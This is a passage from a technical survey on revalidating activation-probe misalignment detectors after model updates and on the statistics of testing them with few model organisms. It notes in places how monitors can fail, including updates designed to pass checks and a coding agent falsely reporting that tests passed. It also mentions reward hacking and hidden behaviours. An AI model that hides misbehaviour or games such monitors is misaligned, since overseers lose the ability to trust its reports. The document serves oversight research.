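so only movement along the probe's own direction matters. Suppose *w* is (1, 0) and a prompt's activations are (2, 3). If they move to (2, 9), the score does not change, although a flag that measures distance would probably fire. If they move only to (3, 3), the score rises by 1, which may carry a harmless prompt over the threshold.

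The amount of change inside a model is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", then applied them unchanged to later models built on the same bases. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had turned by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and larger turns did not predict larger losses.

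A checkpoint flag fires once for the whole update, before the new model goes into use. The tester can run the same stored cases through both checkpoints and compare the detector's scores, which measures part of the detector's failure directly instead of relying on novelty. Flags for single inputs have no such comparison. But one wrong decision about a checkpoint affects every later conversation, and the tester has far fewer updates than conversations to test the flag on. Single-input flags based on activations also need rechecking after an update, because their baseline for familiar inputs came from the old weights.

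### Fine-tuning breaks more probes than compression

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect four things in prompts: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and dangerous requests among harmless lookalikes. Duan then froze the probes and tested them after 12 kinds of model update. With six layers and five training samples per probe, this gave 2,520 pairs of probe and update.

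Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. The others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with little compute by training small matrices and adding them to the original weights. Developers can keep these matrices separate, merge them into the weights, or train them on top of a quantised model (QLoRA).

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
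|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard quantisation** | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| **Quantisation of weights only** | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| **Quantisation of weights and activations** | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| **LoRA** | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| **Merged LoRA** | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| **QLoRA** | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Overall, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of quantisation cells and 43% to 54% of fine-tuning cells. Quantisation is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, unlike fine-tuning, which is meant to change it.

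The drop in performance also depended on the probe's task. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that distinguish dangerous requests from lookalikes. For high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points.

In most cases the activations still contained the information. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models in 42 cells recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In a separate check on 12 cells, probes on the model's responses lost 0.082 AUROC, while probes on prompts lost 0.030. Detectors of lying or sabotage usually read responses, so they may be more fragile than the main results suggest.

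### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also built a predictor that could serve as an early checkpoint flag. It estimates how much a probe's AUROC will fall on an updated model without testing the probe on that model. Its inputs include the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two classes in the original activations.

The predictor could do well just by learning that fine-tuning lowers AUROC more than quantisation does. Duan therefore compared it with lookup tables of averages, such as the average fall in AUROC for each update and layer. The results table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC within the withheld groups.

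| Withheld from training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **One update at a time** | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| **One probe task at a time** | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| **One model at a time** | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| **One family of updates at a time** | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Duan had required a gain of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests, and the predictor reached that gain in three. It fell short in the test on new models, where it had only one model to learn from each time.

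The largest gain came from withholding a whole family, but this test was easier than it looks because when Duan withheld LoRA, merged LoRA stayed in the training data, and probes failed in nearly the same cells under both. Withholding all the fine-tuning families together would better test a new kind of update. Duan also picked the best of up to 16 versions of the predictor and the best of eight lookup tables based on their results on the withheld groups, which may favour the predictor.

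The predictor is still useful for deciding what to recheck first. An operator with time to recheck 30% of the cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large falls by using it than by using simpler ways of choosing. Duan warns against using it to exempt any probe from rechecking.

### Moving the activations back

Because the information usually survives, Duan tried a repair called realignment. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both checkpoints and fits a matrix *A* that maps the new activations approximately onto the old ones. For a new prompt with activations *x*′, the old probe scores *Ax*′.

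Of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired them all. It failed when Duan shuffled the pairs so that the old and new activations came from different prompts, which suggests that matching the prompts matters. The standard was lenient, since realignment only had to recover half the lost AUROC or raise it above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.60 and recovered to 0.71 would pass. Recoveries were much better than this for personal information, where AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

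### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the false positive rate of frozen probes at their old thresholds, which Duan did not. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and kept the probes and thresholds fixed through 16 public model updates. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, giving 18 main results. They counted a probe as damaged if its false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

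The rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 and fell by at least half in one. These are some of the results:

| Update | False positive rate, relative to before | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat** | 17.4 times | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| **Gemma-2-9B, base to chat** | 6.8 times | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
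| **Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B** | 3.2 times | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat** | 1.6 times | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| **Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2** | 0.055 times | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the worst case (the table's first row), the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table's ratio is slightly larger because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the harmless prompts. At another layer of the same model, the probe flagged 48.0% of harmless requests containing alarming words, up from 5.3%. Yet AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and it changed by no more than that in any of the 18 results.

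The last row is more dangerous. False alarms almost disappeared, which an operator might welcome, but recall halved.

Eight of the nine results in the first batch of updates were damaged, but only three of the nine in the second. Most of the first batch turned base models into chat models, while most of the second updated existing chat models. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two batches, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

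The content of an update's training data also affects the false positive rate. When Mistral-7B was fine-tuned for 25 steps, the rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target after training on general instructions and 21 times its target after training on one of the safety datasets. Longer training did not make this worse, so an operator shouldn't assume that a brief fine-tune is harmless.

### Estimating the new false positive rate

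An operator can detect such shifts without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new checkpoint. Shire and Kim's estimate requires only the mean and standard deviation of the scores on these prompts, μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it.

Suppose the update shifts and stretches the scores without changing the shape of their distribution. A prompt that used to score *s* now scores

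*s*′ = μ₁ + (*s* − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

It raises an alarm if *s*′ is at least the old threshold, *T*. Rearranging the formula, this happens when

(*s* − μ₀)/σ₀ ≥ (*T* − μ₁)/σ₁

The left side is the number of standard deviations by which the prompt's old score exceeded the old mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of harmless prompts that satisfy this condition is 1 − Φ((*T* − μ₁)/σ₁), where Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The old false positive rate has the same form, so the estimated ratio of new to old is

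*G* = [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₀)/σ₀)]

The flag fires if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

For example, suppose harmless scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with the threshold at 2.33 for a 1% false positive rate. After the update, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.25. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5)/1.25 = 1.46 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated false positive rate is 7.2%. *G* is about 7, so the flag fires. The higher mean alone would have raised the rate to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone to 3.1%.

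To test whether the mean and spread explain the change in the false positive rate, Shire and Kim used the actual old scores in place of a bell curve. Their calculation was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 57 of 63 cells from the second batch, but most of those cells were easy because the rate had barely moved. Among the 22 cells where it had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the calculation succeeded in 17, compared with nine when it used only the shift in the mean. These calculations took the new mean and spread from the same prompts whose false positive rate they were explaining. Predicting the change with the flag is harder, because the flag takes the mean and spread from the stored prompts and Shire and Kim score it on different ones.

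### Comparing checks as flags

They compared several checks on 156 cells from the first batch, each combining an update, a dataset and a layer. About two-thirds of the cells were damaged. Treating each cell as a group gives a hit rate and a clearance rate:

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| **AUROC rule:** fires if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
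| **Estimated rate:** fires if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5 | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| **Direct count:** counts stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| **Distribution test:** fires if the harmless scores have changed in any clear way | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule, which uses two of Duan's criteria, missed nearly all the damage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares score distributions, is effectively a novelty flag. It caught the most damage but also fired on nearly half of the undamaged cells, because scores can change a lot without moving many harmless prompts across the threshold. A general measure of similarity between the two models' activations was no better at indicating damage. For Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet the false positive rate tripled.

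The direct count and the estimate performed about equally well. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% threshold, the old count depends on only about ten high scores. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores but assumes they follow a bell curve. An operator can calculate both from the same scores.

These percentages are less certain than they would be with 156 independent cells, because the cells come from only seven updates. On the Qwen2.5-7B update, the estimate flagged only about one in three damaged layers. Shire and Kim also chose the factor of two after seeing the first results. On nine separate fine-tuning runs, the estimate flagged 95.9% of damaged cells and cleared 98.8% of undamaged ones. But on the six runs that used safety data, the share of undamaged cells it cleared fell from 98.7% to 78.4% when Shire and Kim removed test prompts that had leaked into one of the training sets. They could not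 explain the drop.

### What counts as failure, and which repair fits

None of Shire and Kim's 18 main results count as failures under Duan's criteria, but 11 do under Shire and Kim's own. The two definitions cover different problems. If all scores rise together, their ranking stays the same but false alarms increase. If an update lowers only the scores of harmful prompts, AUROC and recall fall but the false positive rate stays at 1%. The estimated-rate check would miss this second kind of failure, so an operator needs labelled misaligned cases as well as harmless ones.

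The AUROC losses also differ in size. The median fall was about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's fine-tuning runs, compared with 0.037 for LoRA in Duan's. The two studies used different models, data and tasks, and we can't tell from either one which of these differences matters.

When the new checkpoint preserves the ranking, the operator can keep the probe and set a new threshold using the checkpoint's scores on harmless prompts. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts, and the false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-batch results. The stored prompts have to resemble normal traffic, or the new threshold will be wrong for it. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, recalibrates every release of a security detector using that release's scores on harmless inputs. However, resetting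 the threshold corrects only the false positive rate. After the base-to-chat Mistral update, recall with the new threshold was 35.1%, compared with 39.6% before the update.

Realignment is meant to fix the other problem, a damaged ranking. Shire and Kim found that it preserved AUROC in their tests, but their probes had lost little AUROC to begin with. After realignment, the false positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one way of fitting the matrix, and in 13 with another that allows only rotations and reflections. Duan does not specify how to fit the matrix. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore also measure its false positive rate and set a new threshold if necessary.

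### Probes built on distances to anchors

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, try to make the probe itself less dependent on one set of weights. They choose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new prompt by the angle between its activations, *u*, and those of each anchor, *v*:

angle = arccos(*u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|))

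With 300 anchors, every prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the model's size, and the probe learns from these angles. The probe's global version joins the activations from several layers before calculating the angles, while its local version uses one layer.

They trained probes to separate dangerous requests from harmless lookalikes, then fine-tuned the monitored models to refuse harmful requests. For each model, the table gives the range of average drops in AUROC, in percentage points, across four LoRA and QLoRA settings.

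| Model | Standard probe | Global anchored probe | Local anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 8.0–9.8 | 3.3–4.2 | 4.0–7.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 4.8–8.1 | 0.1–1.2 | 6.5–13.0 |

The global version lost much less than the standard probe, but the local one was often worse than the standard probe on the larger model. If an update simply rotated all the activations, recalculating the anchors with the new checkpoint would cancel the rotation. Bakker and Louizos found that recalculating the anchors was not reliably better than keeping the old ones, so something other than cancelling a rotation must explain most of the benefit.

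The standard probes' losses are also a reason not to assume that some tasks are safe. The test prompts came from the same collection as those for Duan's most stable task, where few probes lost as much as five points. The fine-tuning data may explain the difference.

An operator would still need to recheck an anchored probe. Bakker and Louizos report only AUROC for these updates, which doesn't show whether the probe's old threshold still works. The probe can also fail after larger changes to the model. When they moved probes that predict whether maths answers are correct to GPT-OSS-20B, a model from another family, AUROC was 52.4%, close to chance, while probes trained directly on that model reached 78.7%.

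### Updates that teach new misbehaviour

Nearly all of these probes detect harmful, high-stakes or private content in users' prompts, not misalignment in the model. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, come closer to testing a misalignment detector. Their monitor detects reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work. They trained it on activations from two versions of each model, one fine-tuned only on reward hacking and one only on ordinary instructions. They then applied it, with a fixed threshold, to versions fine-tuned on mixtures of the two. Its F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 0.76 and 0.95 against GPT-4o's judgments. This is encouraging, but the new versions only mixed behaviours that the monitor had been trained on, and the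 test did not include an out-of-range flag.

A check on harmless prompts can't reveal misbehaviour that the update itself introduced. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a coding agent to hide failed tests. Its activations on stored harmless prompts may barely change, so the false positive rate stays at 1% and the check raises no flag, even if the detector misses every new lie. Stored misaligned cases help only if the new misbehaviour resembles them. Retraining the detector on the new checkpoint may not help either, since the probes that Cooney and colleagues retrained for each organism still missed many of the lies it was trained to tell. Someone who controls the update can also design it to pass such checks, as Shire and Kim showed.

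### Revalidating a detector after an update

The operator should treat every new checkpoint as outside the validated range until it passes the following steps. If there are too many detectors to check at once, the operator can use a predictor like Duan's to decide which to check first.

1. Before the update, store the detector, its threshold and several thousand harmless cases with their scores. Store labelled misaligned cases too, and write down the lowest acceptable recall and the highest acceptable false positive rate.
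2. Run the harmless cases through the new checkpoint in the format that real conversations will use. For a detector that reads responses, have the new checkpoint write them and check that they are harmless.
3. Count the false positives at the old threshold and calculate *G*. If the count breaks the written limit, or *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5, the checkpoint flag fires.
4. Whether or not it fires, run the labelled misaligned cases and measure recall at the old threshold. Then measure AUROC using both sets.
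5. If AUROC has held but the false positive rate has moved, set a new threshold on some of the harmless cases and check it on the rest. If AUROC has fallen, realign or retrain the detector first.
6. Measure recall again. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which sets false positive limits for language models used as classifiers, recommends rejecting the classifier if meeting the limit leaves recall too low. The same rule suits a misalignment detector.
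7. Refit any single-input flag that reads activations, set its threshold on the new checkpoint's harmless cases, and test it again on held-out groups.
8. Look for misbehaviour that the update may have introduced by running the new checkpoint in realistic environments and checking what it did. Rebuild some of the model organisms from the new checkpoint, verify their labels, and test the detector and flag on them.

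## How much a handful of model organisms can show

A flag test often produces thousands of transcripts from fewer than 20 organisms. If the operator wants to predict how the flag will do on an untested organism, the sample size is the number of independent organisms. More transcripts from one organism only make the estimate for that organism more precise.

*KinyaMed* (2026) describes an extreme case of the same problem, a test set with 17,942 rows that are all variants of nine sentences. An operator needs to know how the result would change with nine different sentences, which requires resampling whole sentences, each with all its variants. Resampling individual rows only shows how the result would change with more variants of the same nine.

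Whether answers or organisms are treated as the sample matters even when the organisms behave much alike. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) sampled 1,344 answers from each of three organisms, one trained on medicine, one on finance and one on sports. On prompts from outside those subjects, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, an average of 29.5%. The 95% interval extends about 1.4 percentage points either side of that average if all 4,032 answers are treated as independent, but about 11 points if the three organisms are treated as the sample.

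### What 1,600 transcripts are worth

Suppose *n* organisms supply *m* transcripts each, and *r* is the correlation between a flag's results on two transcripts from the same organism. This is the share of the variation in firing that comes from differences between organisms. If *r* is 0, results from the same organism are no more alike than results from different organisms. The flag fires on either all or none of an organism's transcripts when *r* is 1, so one transcript per organism would be enough.

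If single results have variance σ², the average over all the transcripts has variance

(σ² / *nm*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

because each transcript is correlated with the *m* − 1 others from its organism. An average over *N* independent cases would have variance σ²/*N*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*:

*N* = *nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With eight organisms, 200 transcripts each and a correlation of 0.3 between transcripts from the same organism, the 1,600 transcripts give about as much information as 26 independent ones (1,600/60.7). The correlation would be about 0.3 if the flag fired on 77% of transcripts from half the organisms and 23% from the other half. For a firing rate of 50%, 1,600 independent transcripts would give a 95% interval of about 2.5 points either side, while 26 would give about 19. The interval should be wider still, about 23 points either side, because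 the tester has to estimate the spread between organisms from only eight of them.

The tester can't measure *r* well with eight organisms either, and the effective number of independent cases depends heavily on it. The same 1,600 transcripts are equivalent to about 77 independent cases if *r* is 0.1, but nine if *r* is 0.9. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, questions generated from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, so the benchmark was equivalent to about 130 independent questions. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends using the number of independent units as the main sample size for claims about new people or other new units, since *r* is rarely known precisely.

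The figure of 26 applies only to an average rate. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that the same data can have different effective sizes for different questions. In one experiment, about 1,000 rows drawn as whole documents were equivalent to 217 independent rows for placing a cutoff at the median, but 621 for placing one at the 95th percentile. The effective size for a cutoff depends on whether rows from the same document tend to fall on the same side of it. A tester who sets the flag's threshold on cases from several groups therefore needs to calculate the effective size separately for that threshold.

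A claim about whole organisms, such as that the flag fires often enough on every organism where the detector fails, can be tested only once per organism, with a yes-or-no result. Eight organisms therefore give at most eight results.

### No misses in seven organisms

Call an organism *failing* if the detector's accuracy on it falls below the pass mark, and call it a *miss* if the flag then fires too rarely. Suppose the flag's true miss rate on new failing organisms is *a*. If the organisms are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* of them is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of *a*, this chance has to be no more than some small number *d*, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

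(1 − *a*)ⁿ ≤ *d*

Taking logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *a*) ≤ log(*d*). Since log(1 − *a*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ log(*d*) / log(1 − *a*)

Showing that the miss rate is below 10% therefore takes 29 failing organisms without a miss, and showing that it is below 5% takes 59. Solving for *a* instead gives the highest miss rate consistent with the result, 1 − *d*^(1/*n*). With no misses in seven organisms, the true miss rate could still be as high as 35%, and with no misses in 13, it could be as high as 21%. With one miss, showing a rate below 10% takes 46 organisms instead of 29.

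*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same bound to safety tests that find no harmful outputs. The rule of three, a common shortcut, approximates this bound as 3/*n*. It works for 59 organisms, giving 5.1%, but for seven it gives 43%, which is too high, so small tests need the exact formula. Gao used the bound to decide how many independent harmless groups a threshold needs, so the web-agent monitor, which had only 23, abstained.

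*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* tests a method that fine-tunes a small fraction of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already hides the behaviour usually learns to show it openly with less training than other models need. The method distinguished all seven AuditBench organisms from the ordinary Qwen3-14B model, but seven successes out of seven are still compatible with failure on up to 35% of similar organisms.

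The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds for each of the seven organisms. Even if all 35 runs succeeded, treating them as independent would wrongly lower the limit to 8%, because the seeds only show how results vary on the same seven organisms. "Similar organisms" is also a narrow category, since all seven share a base model and had to show their behaviour clearly to pass the screening.

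Putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is another mistake. A tester who saw no misses in the 1,600 transcripts might enter the effective sample size of 26 and get an upper limit of 11% on the miss rate. Kaur explains that the exact calculation needs a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is not a count of trials. A beta-binomial model represents the correlation directly by giving each organism its own miss rate. Correlation also makes a result with no misses more likely by chance, so zero misses in correlated transcripts is weaker evidence than zero misses in the same number of independent ones.

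### How many failing organisms a test needs

Only organisms on which the detector fails count towards the flag's hit rate. If the detector fails on 40% of organisms, the tester needs about 20 organisms to get eight on which it fails.

Suppose the flag truly fires on 80% of failing organisms, and the tester wants to show that it does better than a coin toss. With eight failing organisms, a coin would get at least six hits 14.5% of the time and at least seven hits 3.5% of the time. The flag therefore needs seven hits to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. The chance that it gets them is the test's *power*:

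8 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2 + 0.8⁸ = 0.336 + 0.168 = 0.503

A good flag would fail this test about half the time. With 20 organisms on which the detector fails, the flag needs 15 hits to pass, and a good flag's chance of passing rises to 80%. If the detector fails on 40% of organisms, finding 20 such cases takes about 50 organisms.

Some tests have too few groups to reach significance at the 5% level, whatever the results. For example, a sign test checks whether results fall on one side more often than coin tosses would. If five groups all agree, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so the test needs at least six groups, which give 3.1% if they all agree.

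The number of groups also limits how small a p-value the rank correlation between accuracy loss and firing rate can reach. Four groups can be ranked by firing rate in 24 ways. One matches the order of the accuracy losses and one reverses it, so even a perfect correlation has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 8.3%. With five groups, only a perfect correlation gets below 5%, with a p-value of 1.7%. With seven groups, the number of held-out sets in the MOOD study, the correlation must be at least 0.79 in either direction to get below 5%.

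The tester can learn more from the same organisms by comparing those on which the detector fails with the rest. Suppose the detector fails on four of eight organisms, and the flag's firing rate is higher on each of those four than on any of the others. There are 70 ways to choose four organisms from eight, so this would happen about 1.4% of the time if firing were unrelated to failure. Firing on all four failures would not be enough evidence by itself, because a flag that fired at random on half of all organisms would do so 6.25% of the time.

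*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to statistics for grouped data, warns that such tests are not exact if the two sets of groups differ systematically in other ways. For example, if the four failing organisms share a base model, the flag may be reacting to the base model.

Studies of ordinary classifiers can use far more models. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) tested a measure that predicts how well image classifiers will handle unfamiliar data, using rank correlations across 27 models in one set of tests and 44 in another. The power to detect a true correlation of at least 0.7 was above 96% with 27 models, but would be roughly 50% with eight organisms, by the usual approximation. Even with 44 models, one of the weaker correlations, 0.31, had a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.56.

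### What leave-one-organism-out results hide

In leave-one-organism-out testing, each detector trains on nearly all the data, so it is a good proxy for the final detector. However, the results are not independent, which violates an assumption of the calculations above.

When each of eight organisms is held out in turn, any two training sets share six of their seven organisms. One organism with bad labels can therefore distort the detector and flag in seven of the eight tests. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues explain that leaving out one case at a time gives nearly unbiased estimates, but the estimates vary more because the models are trained on such similar data. They recommend splitting the data into five to ten parts as a reasonable compromise. Holding out one of eight organisms at a time falls within that range. Holding out two at a time would reduce the overlap but leave only six for training.

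Organisms can also belong to the same family. The 13 belief-verified organisms that Cooney and colleagues built combine seven hidden behaviours, which fall into three families, with two closely related base models. Suppose a detector failed on all 13 and a flag missed none of them. The highest miss rate that this result allows depends on the claim:

| The claim is about new... | Independent units | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
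|---|---|---|
| **Organisms, if all 13 are independent** | 13 | 21% |
| **Behaviours** | 7 | 35% |
| **Families of behaviour** | 3 | 63% |
| **Base models** | 2 | 78% |

If the tester treats related organisms as independent, the test will produce too many false positives. *Cluster-Robust Inference* reports that this gets worse as the sample grows while the number of groups stays the same. Grouping too broadly reduces power and leaves few groups for measuring the variation. One cautious rule in the guide is to use the grouping that gives the largest uncertainty.

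A single organism can also produce most of an apparent relationship. Suppose accuracy loss and firing rate have a rank correlation of 0 across seven organisms. Adding an eighth with the largest loss and the highest firing rate raises the correlation to 0.33. The tester should therefore recalculate the result with each organism left out in turn, which requires no retraining, and publish the range, as Mahbub and Biswas did for their 27 models.

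None of these checks corrects for the way researchers choose organisms. Statistical formulas assume a random sample, but researchers pick behaviours they can train and verify. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has a similar limitation because its 20 language models are not a random sample.

The training recipe may also affect the result, as it did in AuditBench. *How to train your model organism* (2026) scored organisms trained on medical questions by criteria meant to indicate realism, and found that the scores correlated with how the organisms fared in audits. The study does not show that realism caused the differences in audit results.

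The 95% limits therefore apply to further organisms that researchers choose and build in the same way. Applying them to a model that became misaligned during ordinary training requires a separate argument that such a model resembles the organisms.

### Exact tests, bootstraps and hierarchical models

The tests described so far are exact because they count every possible outcome. They work with any number of organisms as long as their assumptions hold, but they have low power.

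A *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole organisms, much as Hollinsworth and colleagues resampled whole questions to get their intervals. With few organisms, the resulting intervals can be badly wrong. If the flag fires on all seven failing organisms, every resample also has a hit rate of 100%, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, whereas the exact calculation gives a lower limit of 65%. *Cluster-Robust Inference* reports that tests based on this bootstrap produced far too many false positives in some simulations and far too few in others.

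For linear regressions, such as predicting firing rate from accuracy loss, the guide prefers the *wild cluster bootstrap*, which keeps every organism and randomly flips the signs of its residuals (the gaps between the data and the fitted line). All the residuals from one organism flip together, so eight organisms allow 256 (2⁸) sign patterns and five allow only 32. The method often works well, but *Randomization Inference* (2024) notes that its validity with few groups seems to require the explanatory variables to have similar distributions in every group. That is unlikely if the tester chose the organisms for their variety.

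The guide also rejects the rule of thumb that 42 or 50 groups are enough for standard methods. These methods can be fairly reliable with 20 similar groups but unreliable with 200 very dissimilar ones.

A *hierarchical model* assumes that the flag's firing rates on different organisms come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates that distribution's average and spread. The operator needs the spread to predict how often the flag will fire on the next organism, but a small set of organisms gives a poor estimate of it.

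Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, measured this problem with simulated data on the heights of plants growing on two to eight mountains, with an average of 200 plants on each. With fewer than five mountains, the estimated spread between mountains was biased towards zero, and in many fits it was exactly zero. In those fits, tests for an effect of temperature gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. When the analysis ignored the mountains, the false positive rate was about 20% if the effect of temperature varied slightly between mountains, and 80% if it varied more.

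*Should I use fixed effects or random effects* also found that estimates of the spread could be biased with fewer than five groups, although estimates of average effects were less affected. Oberpriller and colleagues advise planning for at least eight groups. If the estimated spread is zero, they recommend estimating each group separately.

With fewer than eight organisms, the main result should come from an exact test and be reported with a table that lists every organism. A hierarchical model can serve as a check, but an estimate of zero spread between organisms is not evidence that the flag will work equally well on the next one.

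### Spending a fixed budget

As transcripts per organism increase, the effective sample size approaches *n*/*r* and then stops growing. With a correlation of 0.3, the figures are:

| Organisms | Transcripts each | Total transcripts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 24 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 26 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 27 |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 52 |
| 32 | 50 | 1,600 | 102 |

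*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives how many cases from a single group match *n*₀ independent ones:

*n*₀(1 − *r*) / (1 − *n*₀*r*)

With *r* at 0.3, 21 transcripts from one organism are worth three independent cases, and no number of transcripts is worth four.

A new organism costs more than a new transcript, but it can still be a better use of the budget. If an organism costs as much as *k* transcripts, the average is most precise for a given budget with about √(*k*(1 − *r*)/*r*) transcripts per organism. For a *k* of 500 and an *r* of 0.3, this is only 34 transcripts. A tester who planned eight organisms with 200 transcripts each could instead make ten with 60 each for the same money, raising the effective sample size from 26 to 32.

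The tester also needs enough transcripts to decide whether the detector failed on each organism, but 50 misaligned cases can be enough when recall is far from the pass mark. If the pass mark is 75% and the detector catches 10 of 50, the 95% interval for recall is about 9% to 31%. A sensible plan is to start with about 50 misaligned cases per organism and add more only for organisms with borderline results, under a rule set in advance.

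Once each organism's status is clear, the first priority should be adding an organism from a new family, followed by another from an existing family, and then more transcripts. As *ASSERT* (2026) notes of audits of generative AI, more transcripts only reduce uncertainty about the rate under the audit's own design.

The tester can also run the detector on many candidate organisms before choosing which ones to use for testing the flag. Selecting organisms on which the detector fails does not bias the hit rate, which covers only those organisms, provided that nobody has seen the flag's results before the selection. The tester should also keep some organisms on which the detector works, to measure the clearance rate.

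### Wording a result that is merely compatible with success

Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number tested. None of the disclosures gave enough information to judge how dependent the cases were on one another. A flag test should report the counts, the unit they refer to and the organisms' families.

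| Result | Wording that goes too far | Wording that the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Four hits on four failing organisms** | The flag detects failure on new organisms. | The flag fired on all four. The true miss rate could still be as high as 53%. |
| **Six hits on eight failing organisms** | The flag is no better than chance. | The flag fired on six of eight. The 95% interval for the hit rate runs from 35% to 97%. |
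| **No failing organisms** | The flag missed no failures. | The detector did not fail on any organism, so the test did not measure the hit rate. |

The first two results could come from an excellent flag or from one that does no better than a coin toss. In the second row, the flag fell short of the pass mark of seven hits, but a flag with a true hit rate of 80% would fall short about half the time.

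The wording should also limit the claim to the kinds of model tested. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), which reports an experiment on two open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, states that the results can't support any claim about models of that size as a class. A full statement about a flag might read: "The ten organisms came from two base models and one training recipe. The detector failed on four of them. The flag fired on all four and on one of the other six. If the organisms are independent, the true miss rate on similar ones could be as high as 53%. The test did not cover other base models or recipes."

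## Misbehaviour that looks like familiar input

Testing on more model organisms gives a better estimate of how often a flag fires, but it can't make a novelty flag fire on misbehaviour that looks familiar. For example, a coding agent might falsely report that all tests passed, using the same sentence it has written after thousands of honest runs. Because neither the request nor the report is new, even a perfect novelty detector would miss the lie, just as it would miss a classifier's errors on familiar images.

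### Why a 1% flag catches 1%

Let *Z* be the flag's input, such as the text of a conversation or the activations at its last token. The flag computes a score *s*(*Z*) and fires if the score is above a threshold *t*.

1. The tester sets *t* so that the flag fires on 1% of familiar harmless cases: P(*s*(*Z*) > *t* | harmless) = 0.01.
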